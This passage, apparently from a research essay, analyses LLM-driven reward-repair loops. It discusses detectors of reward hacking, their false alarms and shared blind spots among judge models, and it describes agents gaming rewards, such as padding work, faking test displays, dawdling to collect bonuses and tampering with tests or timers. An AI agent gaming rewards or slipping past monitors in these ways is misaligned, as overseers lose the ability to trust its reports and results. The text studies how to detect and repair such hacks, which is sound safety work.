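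Results on KeyCorridor are even noisier. The full loop scored 86.7% in the main experiment, but when Wang and colleagues reran it in four smaller tests of other questions, with three or five seeds each, it averaged 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. Compared with those reruns, the 70.7% for the list without warnings looks no worse than the full loop. The gap between having the list and not having it remains, since even the worst rerun did far better than the 11.5% that Haiku reached from numbers alone.

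In a later comparison, Wang and colleagues gave both sides a full description of the interface and the list of advice about common faults. One side wrote a single reward, while the other could revise its reward after seeing training results and warnings. They ran the comparison on both puzzles with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect of revision varied by model and puzzle, and none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

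With ten seeds and this much variance, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result weakens the case that the loop finds faults in the evidence. If a writer that has the list from the start does about as well in one attempt, revision may have helped in the main experiment largely because the writer didn't have the list for its first attempt.

Another possible explanation for the loop's success is that it gives the model several chances to write a good reward, which doesn't require recognising an exploit. Wang and colleagues also tried generating several rewards independently and keeping the one whose trial policy did best. Picking the best of three gave 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, and with ten seeds neither figure was clearly different from the full loop's. In the comparison with matched prompts, a version that made four calls to the model and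 used the same number of training attempts was also competitive. These results would make sense if success depends mostly on which reward the model happens to write. When they trained five DoorKey rewards with five seeds each, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation.

The evidence does not show that names are what allow a model to repair a reward. It does seem to me that without names or some form of selection, Haiku's revisions were unreliable, and on KeyCorridor they were useless. The exploits a writer can recognise therefore depend on its prompt as well as on the model. Wang and colleagues based the list of faults on failures they had already found, so people recognised these faults before Haiku did. Leaving one known fault off the list and checking whether the writer still repairs it would settle the matter, but they did not run that experiment.

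### False alarms

A rule that flags high reward with low success can also flag an agent that isn't exploiting the reward. Haiku's first prompt recommends a one-time bonus of 0.1 to 0.3 for each subgoal. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but seldom gets further, could earn 0.6 per attempt with a success rate below 20%. That meets the condition for possible reward hacking, although the agent is only partway through learning the task. If the writer then cuts the bonuses, it removes the incentive that got the agent that far.

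Wang and colleagues suspect that something like this happened on KeyCorridor. They removed one warning at a time and ran three seeds of each version. Without the hacking warning, success rose from 71% to 100%. But without the warning about stalled learning, which could not have fired, success fell from 71% to 18%. Since success fell 53 points after a change that could have had no effect, the 29-point rise is weak evidence for their suspicion.

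The test of different thresholds does not support the false-alarm explanation for KeyCorridor either. Raising the reward threshold makes the hacking warning rarer, so success should have risen if false alarms were the problem. Instead, it fell from 74% at a threshold of 0.3 to 53% at 0.5 and 48% at 1.0. On DoorKey, success rose from 80% to 94% to 99% across the same thresholds. With at most five seeds for each setting, chance could account for both trends.

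The evidence that the hacking warnings were false alarms is much stronger on two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded every attempt as a failure. The mean reward was around 2,000, so both conditions for the warning held in every round, and Haiku kept removing parts of the reward that had been working. The fault was in the success flag, which Haiku could not edit.

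Replacing the warning with a check on whether returns were rising or falling stopped these false alarms but did not clearly improve performance. On HalfCheetah, the corrected loop averaged 2,215, against 2,190 for a single reward that Haiku never revised. On Hopper, the original loop reached 525, while an agent trained for the same number of attempts on the ordinary reward reached 882. The Hopper agent mainly needed more training, which diagnosing the reward could not provide.

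Other detectors also raise false flags. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports a precision of 78.4% across 15 reinforcement-learning environments, so about one flag in five was false. With one of its prompts, Kezendirane's Llama monitor flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. A human reviewer can dismiss false flags, but in an automatic repair loop each one is likely to cause an edit to a reward that may have been fine. Making the detector less sensitive avoids some of those edits but misses more exploits.

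### Exploits that come with success

The hacking warning requires a success rate below 20%, so it cannot fire on a policy that exploits the reward and also finishes the task. If such a policy succeeds between 20% and 95% of the time, the writer still receives its numbers and might flag the mean reward as suspiciously high. At 95% the loop stops before it computes any warnings or sends the writer any numbers.

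The circling agent could in principle become a case like this by walking until the attempt was almost over and then going to the goal. It would collect up to about 12 points in bonuses and still have a perfect success rate. This version is unlikely in practice because the reward for reaching the goal is only 0.1 on the last permitted step, which the discount shrinks to about 0.0002 at the start of the attempt, and the policy's input does not include the number of steps left.

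A bonus that runs out is more of a problem. Suppose the writer responds to a flooding warning with a half-measure and pays 0.02 for each of the first 100 steps only. After discounting, the agent's options are worth:

| Behaviour | Step bonuses | Goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve in 18 steps | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Never finish | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Take a roundabout route and finish at step 100 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 1.59 |

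The best of the three is to delay and then finish. A policy that learned this reliably would pass the 95% threshold, and the loop would accept the reward even though the agent took more than five times as long as necessary. The average number of steps per attempt would show the delay, but the revision prompt reports only the number of training attempts, the success rate and the mean reward.

A slow agent in a grid puzzle does no harm, but the same structure appears where a language model provides the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study models that grade answers against a written list of criteria. They describe the hacking as often subtle and entangled with several of the grading model's biases. If better answers also tend to have a feature the grading model overvalues, score and quality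 can rise together for a while, and a success measure gives no reason to look for an exploit.

Running the warnings before the stopping check would not catch the dawdling agent, because its success rate would still be far above 20%. A check on the size of the reward could catch it, because without discounting it earns 2.86 per attempt, while solving the puzzle directly earns 1.33. But somebody would have to work out what a legitimate solution should earn, which is much harder for most tasks than for a puzzle on a grid.

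## The argument that the remaining exploits are the unseen ones

A designer who learns of the dawdling agent can add a check on the number of steps, but the new check will have its own gaps. The argument about repair loops generalises from cases like this. Below, to *flag* an exploit means to recognise it and try to patch it.

1. The loop changes the reward only when the writer flags something.
2. The writer flags only some exploits.
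3. A patch stops the flagged exploit from paying and leaves the others as they were.
4. Further training moves the policy towards whatever still pays.

Conclusion: when the writer flags nothing more, the exploits in use are ones it cannot flag.

The idea is older than reward-writing language models. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, considers a system for which some behaviour X scores best. If the designers add a penalty P to exclude X, the next-best behaviour may be X′, the closest thing to X that does not trigger P. For example, designers who ask for human happiness and rule out giving people heroin are likely to get some other drug or trick that works in much the same way. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* applies the idea to a reward modified to stop one unwanted behaviour. That behaviour probably scored well under the old reward, so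 something very similar may replace it.

In Arbital's story, people notice and patch each new misbehaviour, and then another appears. This endless patching is a different problem from unseen exploits. An exploit that closely resembles a known one may even be easy to recognise.

The repair loop stops when the writer fails to flag an exploit, so the exploit that remains is one the writer did not see. Suppose that every patch leads the policy to a new exploit, and that the writer has a 90% chance of flagging each one. On average, the writer will patch nine exploits before missing one. This can happen even if the policy hides nothing and training does not favour exploits that are hard to see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes a similar point about engineering in general, that people can probably fix problems as long as they can see them and try again.

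### A model with 22 exploits

If the writer flags a given exploit with probability d in each round, the exploit survives n rounds with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Repeated rounds could therefore select strongly for exploits that the writer rarely flags.

The probability of recognising the exploit, d from the previous section, is the product of the probabilities of success at each of the three steps. A writer with an 80% chance of success at each step has a d of only about 0.51.

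Take ten exploits that are easy to see (d = 0.9), ten that the writer flags half the time (d = 0.5) and two that are invisible to it (d = 0). The expected numbers remaining are:

| Rounds | d = 0.9 | d = 0.5 | d = 0 | Total | Invisible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.3 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.31 | 2 | 2.3 | 86% |

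After five rounds, the loop has removed almost 90% of the exploits. The number of invisible exploits has not changed, so their share of the total has risen from 9% to about 86%.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. The model assumes that:

- the evidence covers every exploit in every round, whether or not a policy has learned it;
- each d stays the same, and the writer's chances in different rounds are independent;
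- every patch works, blocks only the exploit it was written for and creates no new one.

Models of software reliability make similar assumptions. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists two for a theory by Bishop and Bloomfield: removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others, and the software receives the same kinds of input over time. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) uses the same survival law in continuous form, in which a bug that affects a proportion E of tests survives t random tests with probability e^(−Et).

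The 86% figure depends on the assumptions but is not very sensitive to them. Brady and colleagues mention a suggestion that faults disappear at only 85% of the rate at which testers find them. If 15% of patches fail in the model, about 2.6 exploits remain after five rounds and the invisible share is 76%.

More importantly, d = 0 is an extreme case. Suppose the writer has a 5% chance per round of flagging each of the two hardest exploits. After five rounds, about 1.5 of them should remain, making up 83% of all the exploits expected to remain. After 50 rounds, only about 0.15 of them should remain. A short loop therefore cannot show whether the writer never recognises an exploit or only seldom does. Most of the repair loops discussed so far run for five rounds or fewer.

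Real exploits would not fall into three groups either. Brady and colleagues show that when a large program has many bugs with widely varying rates of failure, the overall failure rate falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant and t is the amount of testing, even though the chance that any one bug survives falls exponentially. Halving the failure rate then requires doubling the total amount of testing. If exploits vary similarly, a repair loop will look much more effective in its first few rounds than in later ones.

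### What is true by definition

Part of the conclusion follows from the stopping rule, without any experiment. If a loop stops when the writer flags nothing, any remaining exploits are ones the writer did not flag in the last round. This is true however good the writer is, and even if no exploits remain. The model is not evidence that invisible exploits exist, because the two in its results were built into it.

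The model may also miss an exploit that it is able to flag. If one exploit with d = 0.5 is left, the next round will flag nothing half the time. A loop that starts with the 22 exploits above and stops at the first round that flags nothing leaves about 0.8 exploits with d = 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3 after five full rounds. Waiting for three such rounds in a row would reduce the chance of missing a single remaining exploit with d = 0.5 to one in eight.

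The rest of the argument depends on three empirical claims: that there are exploits the writer hardly ever flags, that training reaches them, and that they do harm.

Gemini flagged none of Kezendirane's 25 new padding episodes, which is some evidence for the first. If the episodes count as independent trials, d for that exploit is probably below 11%, at least for that model and those prompts. But Kezendirane scripted the padding, so the result does not show that training would have produced it.

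Some exploits do much more harm than others. An agent that dawdles in a grid puzzle wastes some computing time, whereas a robot that throws packages will break things. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the standard syllabus for software testers, states that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none, and that some defects may never cause a failure.

### Objections to the premises

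Premise 1 is false for many loops. In *Eureka*, GPT-4 rewrites the reward in every round, whether or not anything looks wrong, and selection by an outside success metric can discard exploits that GPT-4 never flagged. If each invisible exploit had a 50% chance of being rejected by the metric in each round, an average of about 0.06 of the two would be left after five rounds.

The conclusion then applies only to exploits that also pass the metric, such as the thrown package. The metric gives no protection against these, however many rounds the loop runs.

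Premise 2 can fail when the task is simple enough to check completely. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). If a program must not play in the centre, a person can check every other square and confirm that none is a close substitute. Chess is far too large to check this way, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program does not need endless patches to specify which final positions are good.

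Booth and colleagues' grid task had both advantages, so they could expose a bad reward without anyone spotting the flaw. Nobody can do this for a humanoid robot or a model that writes essays. Premise 2 seems likely to hold to some degree for those tasks. Experiments have to measure how much the reward's writer misses.

Premise 3 often holds for narrow patches. Zhong and colleagues audited benchmarks for language-model agents, including a task that required a working virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents found three independent ways to fake the display, and a patch against any one of them would have left the other two effective.

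A broader patch can block exploits that nobody has seen. For the agent that walked in circles, the writer could forbid that one circle, or it could replace the step bonus with Ng and colleagues' form of shaping. The second change also covers circular routes that no policy has taken. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues suggest moving the timer for a speed test to where the agent cannot modify it, which should protect against many forms of tampering.

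Even a little of this breadth would change the model's results a lot. In five rounds the writer patches nearly 20 exploits. If each patch had an independent 5% chance of also blocking any given invisible exploit, an average of only about 0.7 of the two would remain, so a loop could remove most of what its writer cannot recognise. But the writer can also make things worse, as GPT-4 did when it wrote a penalty for fast spinning that vanished at high speeds. Zhong and colleagues' tests on attacks that their loop had not used are a better guide than this model to how well real patches block exploits they were not written for.

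Arbital proposes a broader, more drastic approach, which is to allow only approved categories of behaviour. The designer no longer has to anticipate each exploit, but does have to describe good behaviour well enough that it isn't excluded. For an open-ended task, that may be as hard as listing the exploits.

Premise 4 fails for exploits that training never reaches. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with other language models judging its answers. They looked for 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, and found them in only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained policy. In three control runs against the most vulnerable of their four main judges, none of these exploits took hold within 300 training steps. The judge had these flaws throughout, but the policy almost never produced an answer that could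 trigger them.

Lyu and colleagues had to add the empty answers to the policy's earlier training data to study exploitation at all. Even then, no exploit took hold in the main runs if its expected starting rate was below about two rewarded answers out of 256 per step. A longer run might have changed that, since exploits with lower starting rates tended to appear later. A patch can also leave honest work as the highest-reward option, in which case further training improves the policy.

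### Unrecognised, unfixable and unreached

These objections leave several different reasons why an exploit might still be in the reward when the loop stops.

| Kind | Has a policy or attacker used it? | Has the writer recognised it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | Yes | No | Better evidence or a different judge |
| Unfixable | Yes | Yes | A change to the task or its environment |
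| Unreached | No | Not yet | A deliberate search |

Only unrecognised exploits fit the argument exactly. A policy uses the exploit and its behaviour can be examined, but the writer still does not flag it, either because the evidence contains no trace of it or because the writer misjudges what the evidence shows.

An exploit is unfixable if the writer understands it but has no acceptable patch. The cause may be something the writer cannot edit, like the success flag on the running tasks, or a verifier that cannot distinguish honest work from fake, as Zhong and colleagues found with a task on secure file deletion. Sometimes a patch exists but also rejects honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues' loop tests each patch by having a solver attempt the task, and reverts the patch if the solver fails. If the writer never finds a patch that passes this test, an exploit it has recognised stays in the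 verifier.

An exploit that no policy has reached may be obvious once a policy uses it. Until then it does no harm, but a reactive loop cannot patch it, and a more capable policy could reach it after the loop has ended.

A loop that runs out of budget can leave exploits that fit none of these kinds. On KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues stopped the loop after about 24 hours, while the attacking model was still finding new exploits. The same loop might have found and patched some of the remaining exploits if it had run for another day.

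Whether an attacker finds an exploit also depends on how many attempts it gets. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), the loop may end early if the attacking model fails to reach the target reward in its allotted attempts. Zhong and colleagues allow three attempts per round. If an attacker had a 20% chance of finding an exploit on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, all three would fail about half the time, and the verifier would then count as robust.

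The conclusion should therefore be weaker than the one at the start of this section. When a loop stops because the writer has flagged nothing, rather than because time has run out, most exploits still in use are ones the writer seldom recognises, or has recognised but could not fix.

### The pesticide paradox

Software testers have known a version of this argument for decades. Beizer (1990) called it the pesticide paradox in *Software Testing Techniques*, writing that any method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". ISTQB teaches the related principle that tests wear out. The same tests become worse at finding new defects when repeated many times, so testers may need to change them or write new ones.

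Brady and colleagues model the paradox mathematically. Testing removes only the bugs it triggers, so bugs outside the testers' focus stay in the program. They say a debugging team usually makes rapid progress and soon reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester then often finds a number of important bugs quite quickly. A repair loop would probably show the same pattern if a model with different weaknesses replaced the reward writer.

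The comparison fails in some important respects. According to Beizer, test suites wear out because programmers learn from feedback and stop making the mistakes that the tests catch. In most repair loops, the model that writes the reward does not change between rounds, though its prompt may. The policy learns instead, and it learns to earn reward whether or not the designer would approve of the method.

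A more serious difference is how much damage the survivors can do. People find software bugs through the failures they cause. In Bishop and Bloomfield's theory, a fault that causes failures at rate λ survives for time t with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. After 1,000 hours of use in which people fixed every fault that caused a failure, each original fault contributes at most one expected failure per 2,718 hours. Any fault that caused frequent failures would almost certainly have been found.

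No such limit applies to reward exploits, because how often a policy uses an exploit is separate from how often the writer flags it. A policy could use an exploit in every attempt while d stays at zero.

The remaining difference is that repairing one exploit can make another more common. Once an exploit stops earning reward, training may shift the policy to another that still does. Fixing one software bug does not normally cause users to trigger another more often, and the reliability models assume that it doesn't. Reward hacking is therefore closer to the original problem with pesticides, where insects that survive the spray can multiply and take over the field.

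## When a model judges behaviour trained on a model's reward

Premise 2, that the writer flags only some exploits, would matter less if a model could judge trained behaviour as well as a person. Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, compared a person's comments with a language model's in the same repair loop. All ten searches using the person's comments produced a racing driver that broke the rules rarely enough to count as valid, but only three did using the model's comments.

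### The Gran Turismo experiment

Gran Turismo 7 is a motor racing simulation game. The researchers, most of them at Sony AI, chose a deliberately vague task: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The loop had no success metric to select by. One round goes as follows.

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms such as progress along the track.
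2. A filter keeps the five that best fit the preferences collected in earlier rounds.
3. The learning algorithm trains a driver on each of the five, for 300 epochs of 6,000 steps.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of drivers, using video and driving data from the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. The program keeps the driver that does best across the comparisons.
5. A person watches that driver and writes comments. GPT-4o reads them alongside the winning reward and its training record, then proposes changes.

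After four rounds, the researchers trained new drivers on the final reward for 1,500 epochs. They ran the whole search ten times, and ran each of two variants ten times as well. One variant replaced the person's comments with text from a language model. The other kept the person but wrote and trained on only one reward per round, which makes it much like Text2Reward.

The final test was a series of four-lap races in which the driver started last of 20 cars. To count as valid, a driver had to stay within limits on time spent touching other cars and time spent off the course. The researchers took these limits from GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level driver, which was trained on a reward that experts had refined by hand. They trained GT Sophy five times and set each limit at the worst figure from those runs. They needed the off-course limit because some drivers gained an advantage by taking illegal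 shortcuts. The loop did not use either limit.

| Feedback | Rewards trained per round | Valid drivers | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Person | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Language model | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between ten and three is too large to put down to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.003), while the difference between ten and eight could easily be luck. One driver from the model-only searches outraced GT Sophy within the limits, so GPT-4o could write an expert-level reward without a person's help, though not reliably.

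### How a good judge can miss violations

Taking the person out of the loop did a lot of damage, even though the judge in step 4, GPT-4.1, looks almost as good as a person. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of drivers from ten of the rounds. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time.

One reason is that the 74% applies to a component that both versions had. GPT-4.1 also chose the best driver in the version where all ten searches succeeded. Only the feedback in step 5 differed, and nobody measured how well the model's feedback matched a person's.

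Choosing the better of two drivers is also easier than deciding whether either is acceptable. If all five drivers in a round hit other cars too often, even a perfect judge will pick one of them. Someone writing comments can say that the winner is unacceptable too.

Average agreement is also a poor measure of how well the judge handles rare cases. Suppose violations decide 7% of the comparisons, and the judge sides with people on 20% of those and 78% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 0.07 × 0.20 + 0.93 × 0.78, or about 74%. These numbers are invented, because Michel Ma and colleagues did not break agreement down this way. But the drivers in the comparisons had a fifth of the full training, so many pairs probably differed in driving skill, which is easier to see than a few seconds off the track. The comparisons did not include any shortcut that a driver learned later in training.

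The experiment has a more serious problem as a test of recognition, because neither version asked a model to watch the driver and list the rules the driver had broken. In the model-only version, the prompt asked for an objective summary of the driver's behaviour, without judging any of it good or bad. GPT-4o then had to work out what needed fixing from a neutral account of at most three minutes of racing. In the other version, the prompt presented the person's comments as ground truth.

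The person's comments could also cover any aspect of driving, not only exploits. One of the authors wrote all of them, perhaps with some idea of how the final test would work. A driver can also exceed the limits through clumsiness, without exploiting anything. The seven invalid drivers therefore can't be counted as seven exploits that a model failed to recognise. They do show that this loop, on its own, usually failed to fix rule-breaking that two timers could measure.

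### Ten proposals with the same ingredients

Writing ten rewards per round helps only if the ten differ. Michel Ma and colleagues took the 200 rewards trained in the searches with human feedback and adjusted each one's weights to match the best-performing reward as closely as possible. The adjusted rewards had an average correlation of nearly 1 with the best one.

GPT-4o kept proposing much the same terms with different weights. Every one of the 200 rewards had a term for progress, one for collisions and one for leaving the track, but only 3.5% had a specific penalty for overtaking off the track. If fixing a fault requires a term that GPT-4o hasn't proposed, generating more rewards is unlikely to produce it, but a person's comment can suggest it.

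This is evidence that the proposals were narrow, but a correlation near 1 does not mean two rewards train the same driver. In one test, the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward until it correlated almost perfectly with the best one, then trained a new driver on it. The new driver finished higher than the earlier one but had more collisions. Collisions take up little of a race, so they have little effect on the correlation, just as rare violations have little effect on average agreement.

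### Benchmarks for spotting reward hacks

Benchmarks test reward hack detection outside a training loop. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions between a user and an AI agent. The agent hacks its reward in 268 of them, in 54 different ways, and behaves properly in the other 249. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

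In January 2026, GPT-5.2 was the best of six models at detecting hacks when each session was judged alone, with a score of 45%. Its score rose to 63% when it could compare sessions in a group. These percentages are F1 scores, not the share of hacks caught. They combine misses and false alarms and are averaged over hacked and benign sessions. The set was split about evenly between the two, so a coin toss would score about 50%. A model with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught only one hack in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved somewhat like this, raising no false alarms but missing very many hacks.

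When the models did flag a session, they usually named the right kind of hack if it was mechanical, such as changing a test or targeting particular test cases. They did much worse when the kind depended on meaning, as with leaked information, misuse of tools or superficial changes of style. Deshpande and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in a sample of sessions and found three recurring reasons for misses:

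- the user in the session had accepted the work;
- the agent had been open about what it was doing;
- the model put the behaviour down to poor engineering.

In all three cases the trace was available, but the judgement was wrong. The last case resembles Gemini's mistake in Kezendirane's clerical task, where Gemini described the padding but called it an incomplete task.

Since comparison helps, repair loops might be improved with little extra compute by having the model compare policies trained on the same task, because they often train several anyway. *Eureka* trains up to 16 per round but gives GPT-4 feedback on only the best one.

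Later results look much better overall, though accuracy varies with the type of exploit. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 cases from six datasets, including TRACE. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962, which is the probability that a random hack receives a higher suspicion score than a random clean case. Two models each classified more than 93% of cases correctly. The four strongest models with complete results were at least 98% accurate on cases of tampering with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% accurate on exploits of the surrounding software environment, though there were at most 43 such cases.

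The same four models also did worse on TRACE and MALT, the two datasets of long sessions with tools. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other data, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. A repair loop for coding agents would have to judge sessions like these.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged 82.5% of the TRACE and MALT cases correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have got at least 68% right on TRACE. Although it is a cheap model, that seems better than GPT-5.2 did in January. The difference may come largely from the prompt. If so, the wording of the question matters about as much as the choice of model.

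A judge's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 on a fixed set of 800 full transcripts, but this fell to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano, a weaker detector, first picked out the suspicious passages for it. In the model-only version of the racing experiment, GPT-4o similarly read only another model's summary.

Sometimes even the full transcript is not enough to tell whether an agent cheated. An agent that copies leaked answers may hand in exactly the same work as one that solved the problem. In a small test in *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a loophole or merely had one available. With records from the system running the test, accuracy was 96%.

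A detector trained on known hacks can be extremely accurate on similar data. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used over 170,000 labelled examples and reached an average AUROC of 0.997 on coding sessions from one model. Transfer to other kinds of data is less certain. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Detection improved on five of the six, but on TRACE the AUROC rose only from 0.716 to 0.742, and on the remaining dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Like the list of faults in the grid puzzles, the training examples help mainly with problems people have already identified.

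For some tasks, premise 2 is weak. Kezendirane cites the EvilGenie experiment, in which leading models were highly effective at spotting hacks in contest-programming problems with clear-cut answers, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

All of these figures probably overstate how well the models detect exploits, though. A benchmark can label as exploits only those that somebody has recognised. Any others are either missing from the data or labelled as honest work.

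### Blind spots that models share

A second model can check the behaviour for exploits missed by the model that wrote the reward. If each model independently misses one exploit in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But the two may have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that both tend to miss, in which case more exploits will go undetected.

In an early demonstration, reported in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 mark a college-application essay against a list of criteria, rewrite it in response to its own comments, and repeat this five times. Human graders marked every version against the same criteria. The model's scores rose and then levelled off high, while the human scores stalled and then fell. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same mistaken ideas of what makes an essay good when writing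 as when marking.

Using the same model as author and judge was not enough to cause the problem. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores also stopped being statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4. A repair loop that writes, judges and revises in one long conversation is closest to the setup that failed, where author and judge saw the same earlier rounds.

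Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found a similar result in programming, where tests that a model wrote after seeing faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. By the same logic, a model that has just written a reward may not be well placed to design checks for it.

Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

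To see what this does to a second check, suppose the writer and the checker each miss a share m of exploits and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). Dividing by m gives the chance that the checker misses an exploit, given that the writer has missed it:

P(checker misses | writer misses) = m + ρ(1 − m)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as they chose the better of two answers. The models were wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). If these models missed exploits at the same rate and with the same correlation, the checker would miss about 60% of the exploits the writer missed, compared with 8% if the misses were independent.

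Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have average correlation ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The same measure was 5.8 for human annotators. Kohli counts disagreement with the majority of 100 people as an error, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading that most people did not. In a repair loop, that would still be a problem if the designer reads the task as most people do.

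The hack-detection data are consistent with this. On TRACE, three of the best models gave the same verdict 91% of the time. When Deshpande and colleagues reran one model on the same sessions, its verdicts matched 90% of the time. Switching to a different leading model therefore changed about as few verdicts as rerunning the same one. Because detection rates were so low, many of the verdicts the models shared must have been wrong.

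Some of this correlation may come from errors in the benchmarks' answer keys. If the key is wrong on a question, every competent model will appear to make the same mistake. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that could come from such questions. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes barely changed the result for weaker models, but a few bad labels could matter more for models that are right 92% of the time. None of these studies measured correlation on exploits in a repair loop, so 60% is a rough guide at best.

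### When a second opinion helps

Models seem to be particularly poor at checking their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using models to check answers to maths, logic and knowledge questions. Models helped least when they checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

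*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this under stricter conditions, with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers in a fresh session, without knowing which model had given them. Models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general.

In the Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 both writes the reward and scores the videos. Any preference for its own answers may be weaker here, because it is judging a robot's movements rather than its own text. But if it misunderstands the instruction when it writes the reward, it may well misunderstand it the same way when it scores the videos.

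In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model. Song also could not verify that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited output.

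The model whose errors correlate least with a leading model's may be a much weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, though a vote among three of the leading models reached 93.3%. A repair loop doesn't need a majority vote, since one justified flag is enough to start an investigation. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and an automatic loop would also act on their false flags.

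Giving the same model different evidence may be a better option. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can catch its own mistakes because it can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim, look up or recompute a fact, and follow checks written by people. The gains from group comparison on TRACE and from system records in BenchShield are consistent with this. The same model can recognise more with a better trace and a narrower question, although somebody still has to think of the question.

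### People judge, and an algorithm finds the fault

Another approach is to leave the judgement to people but spare them from having to explain what is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction g:

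r_new(s, a, s′) = r_old(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares attempts by that policy with attempts by a *reference policy*, an existing policy that doesn't have to be very good. If the new policy has found an exploit, the contrast should help the person see it. The algorithm then fits g so that preferred attempts get a higher total reward than rejected ones.

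Many corrections would fit the same preferences, so the method favours small, targeted ones. It penalises changes to the reward on two kinds of attempt:

- both attempts in a pair that the original reward already ranked correctly;
- the preferred attempt in a pair that the original reward ranked wrongly.

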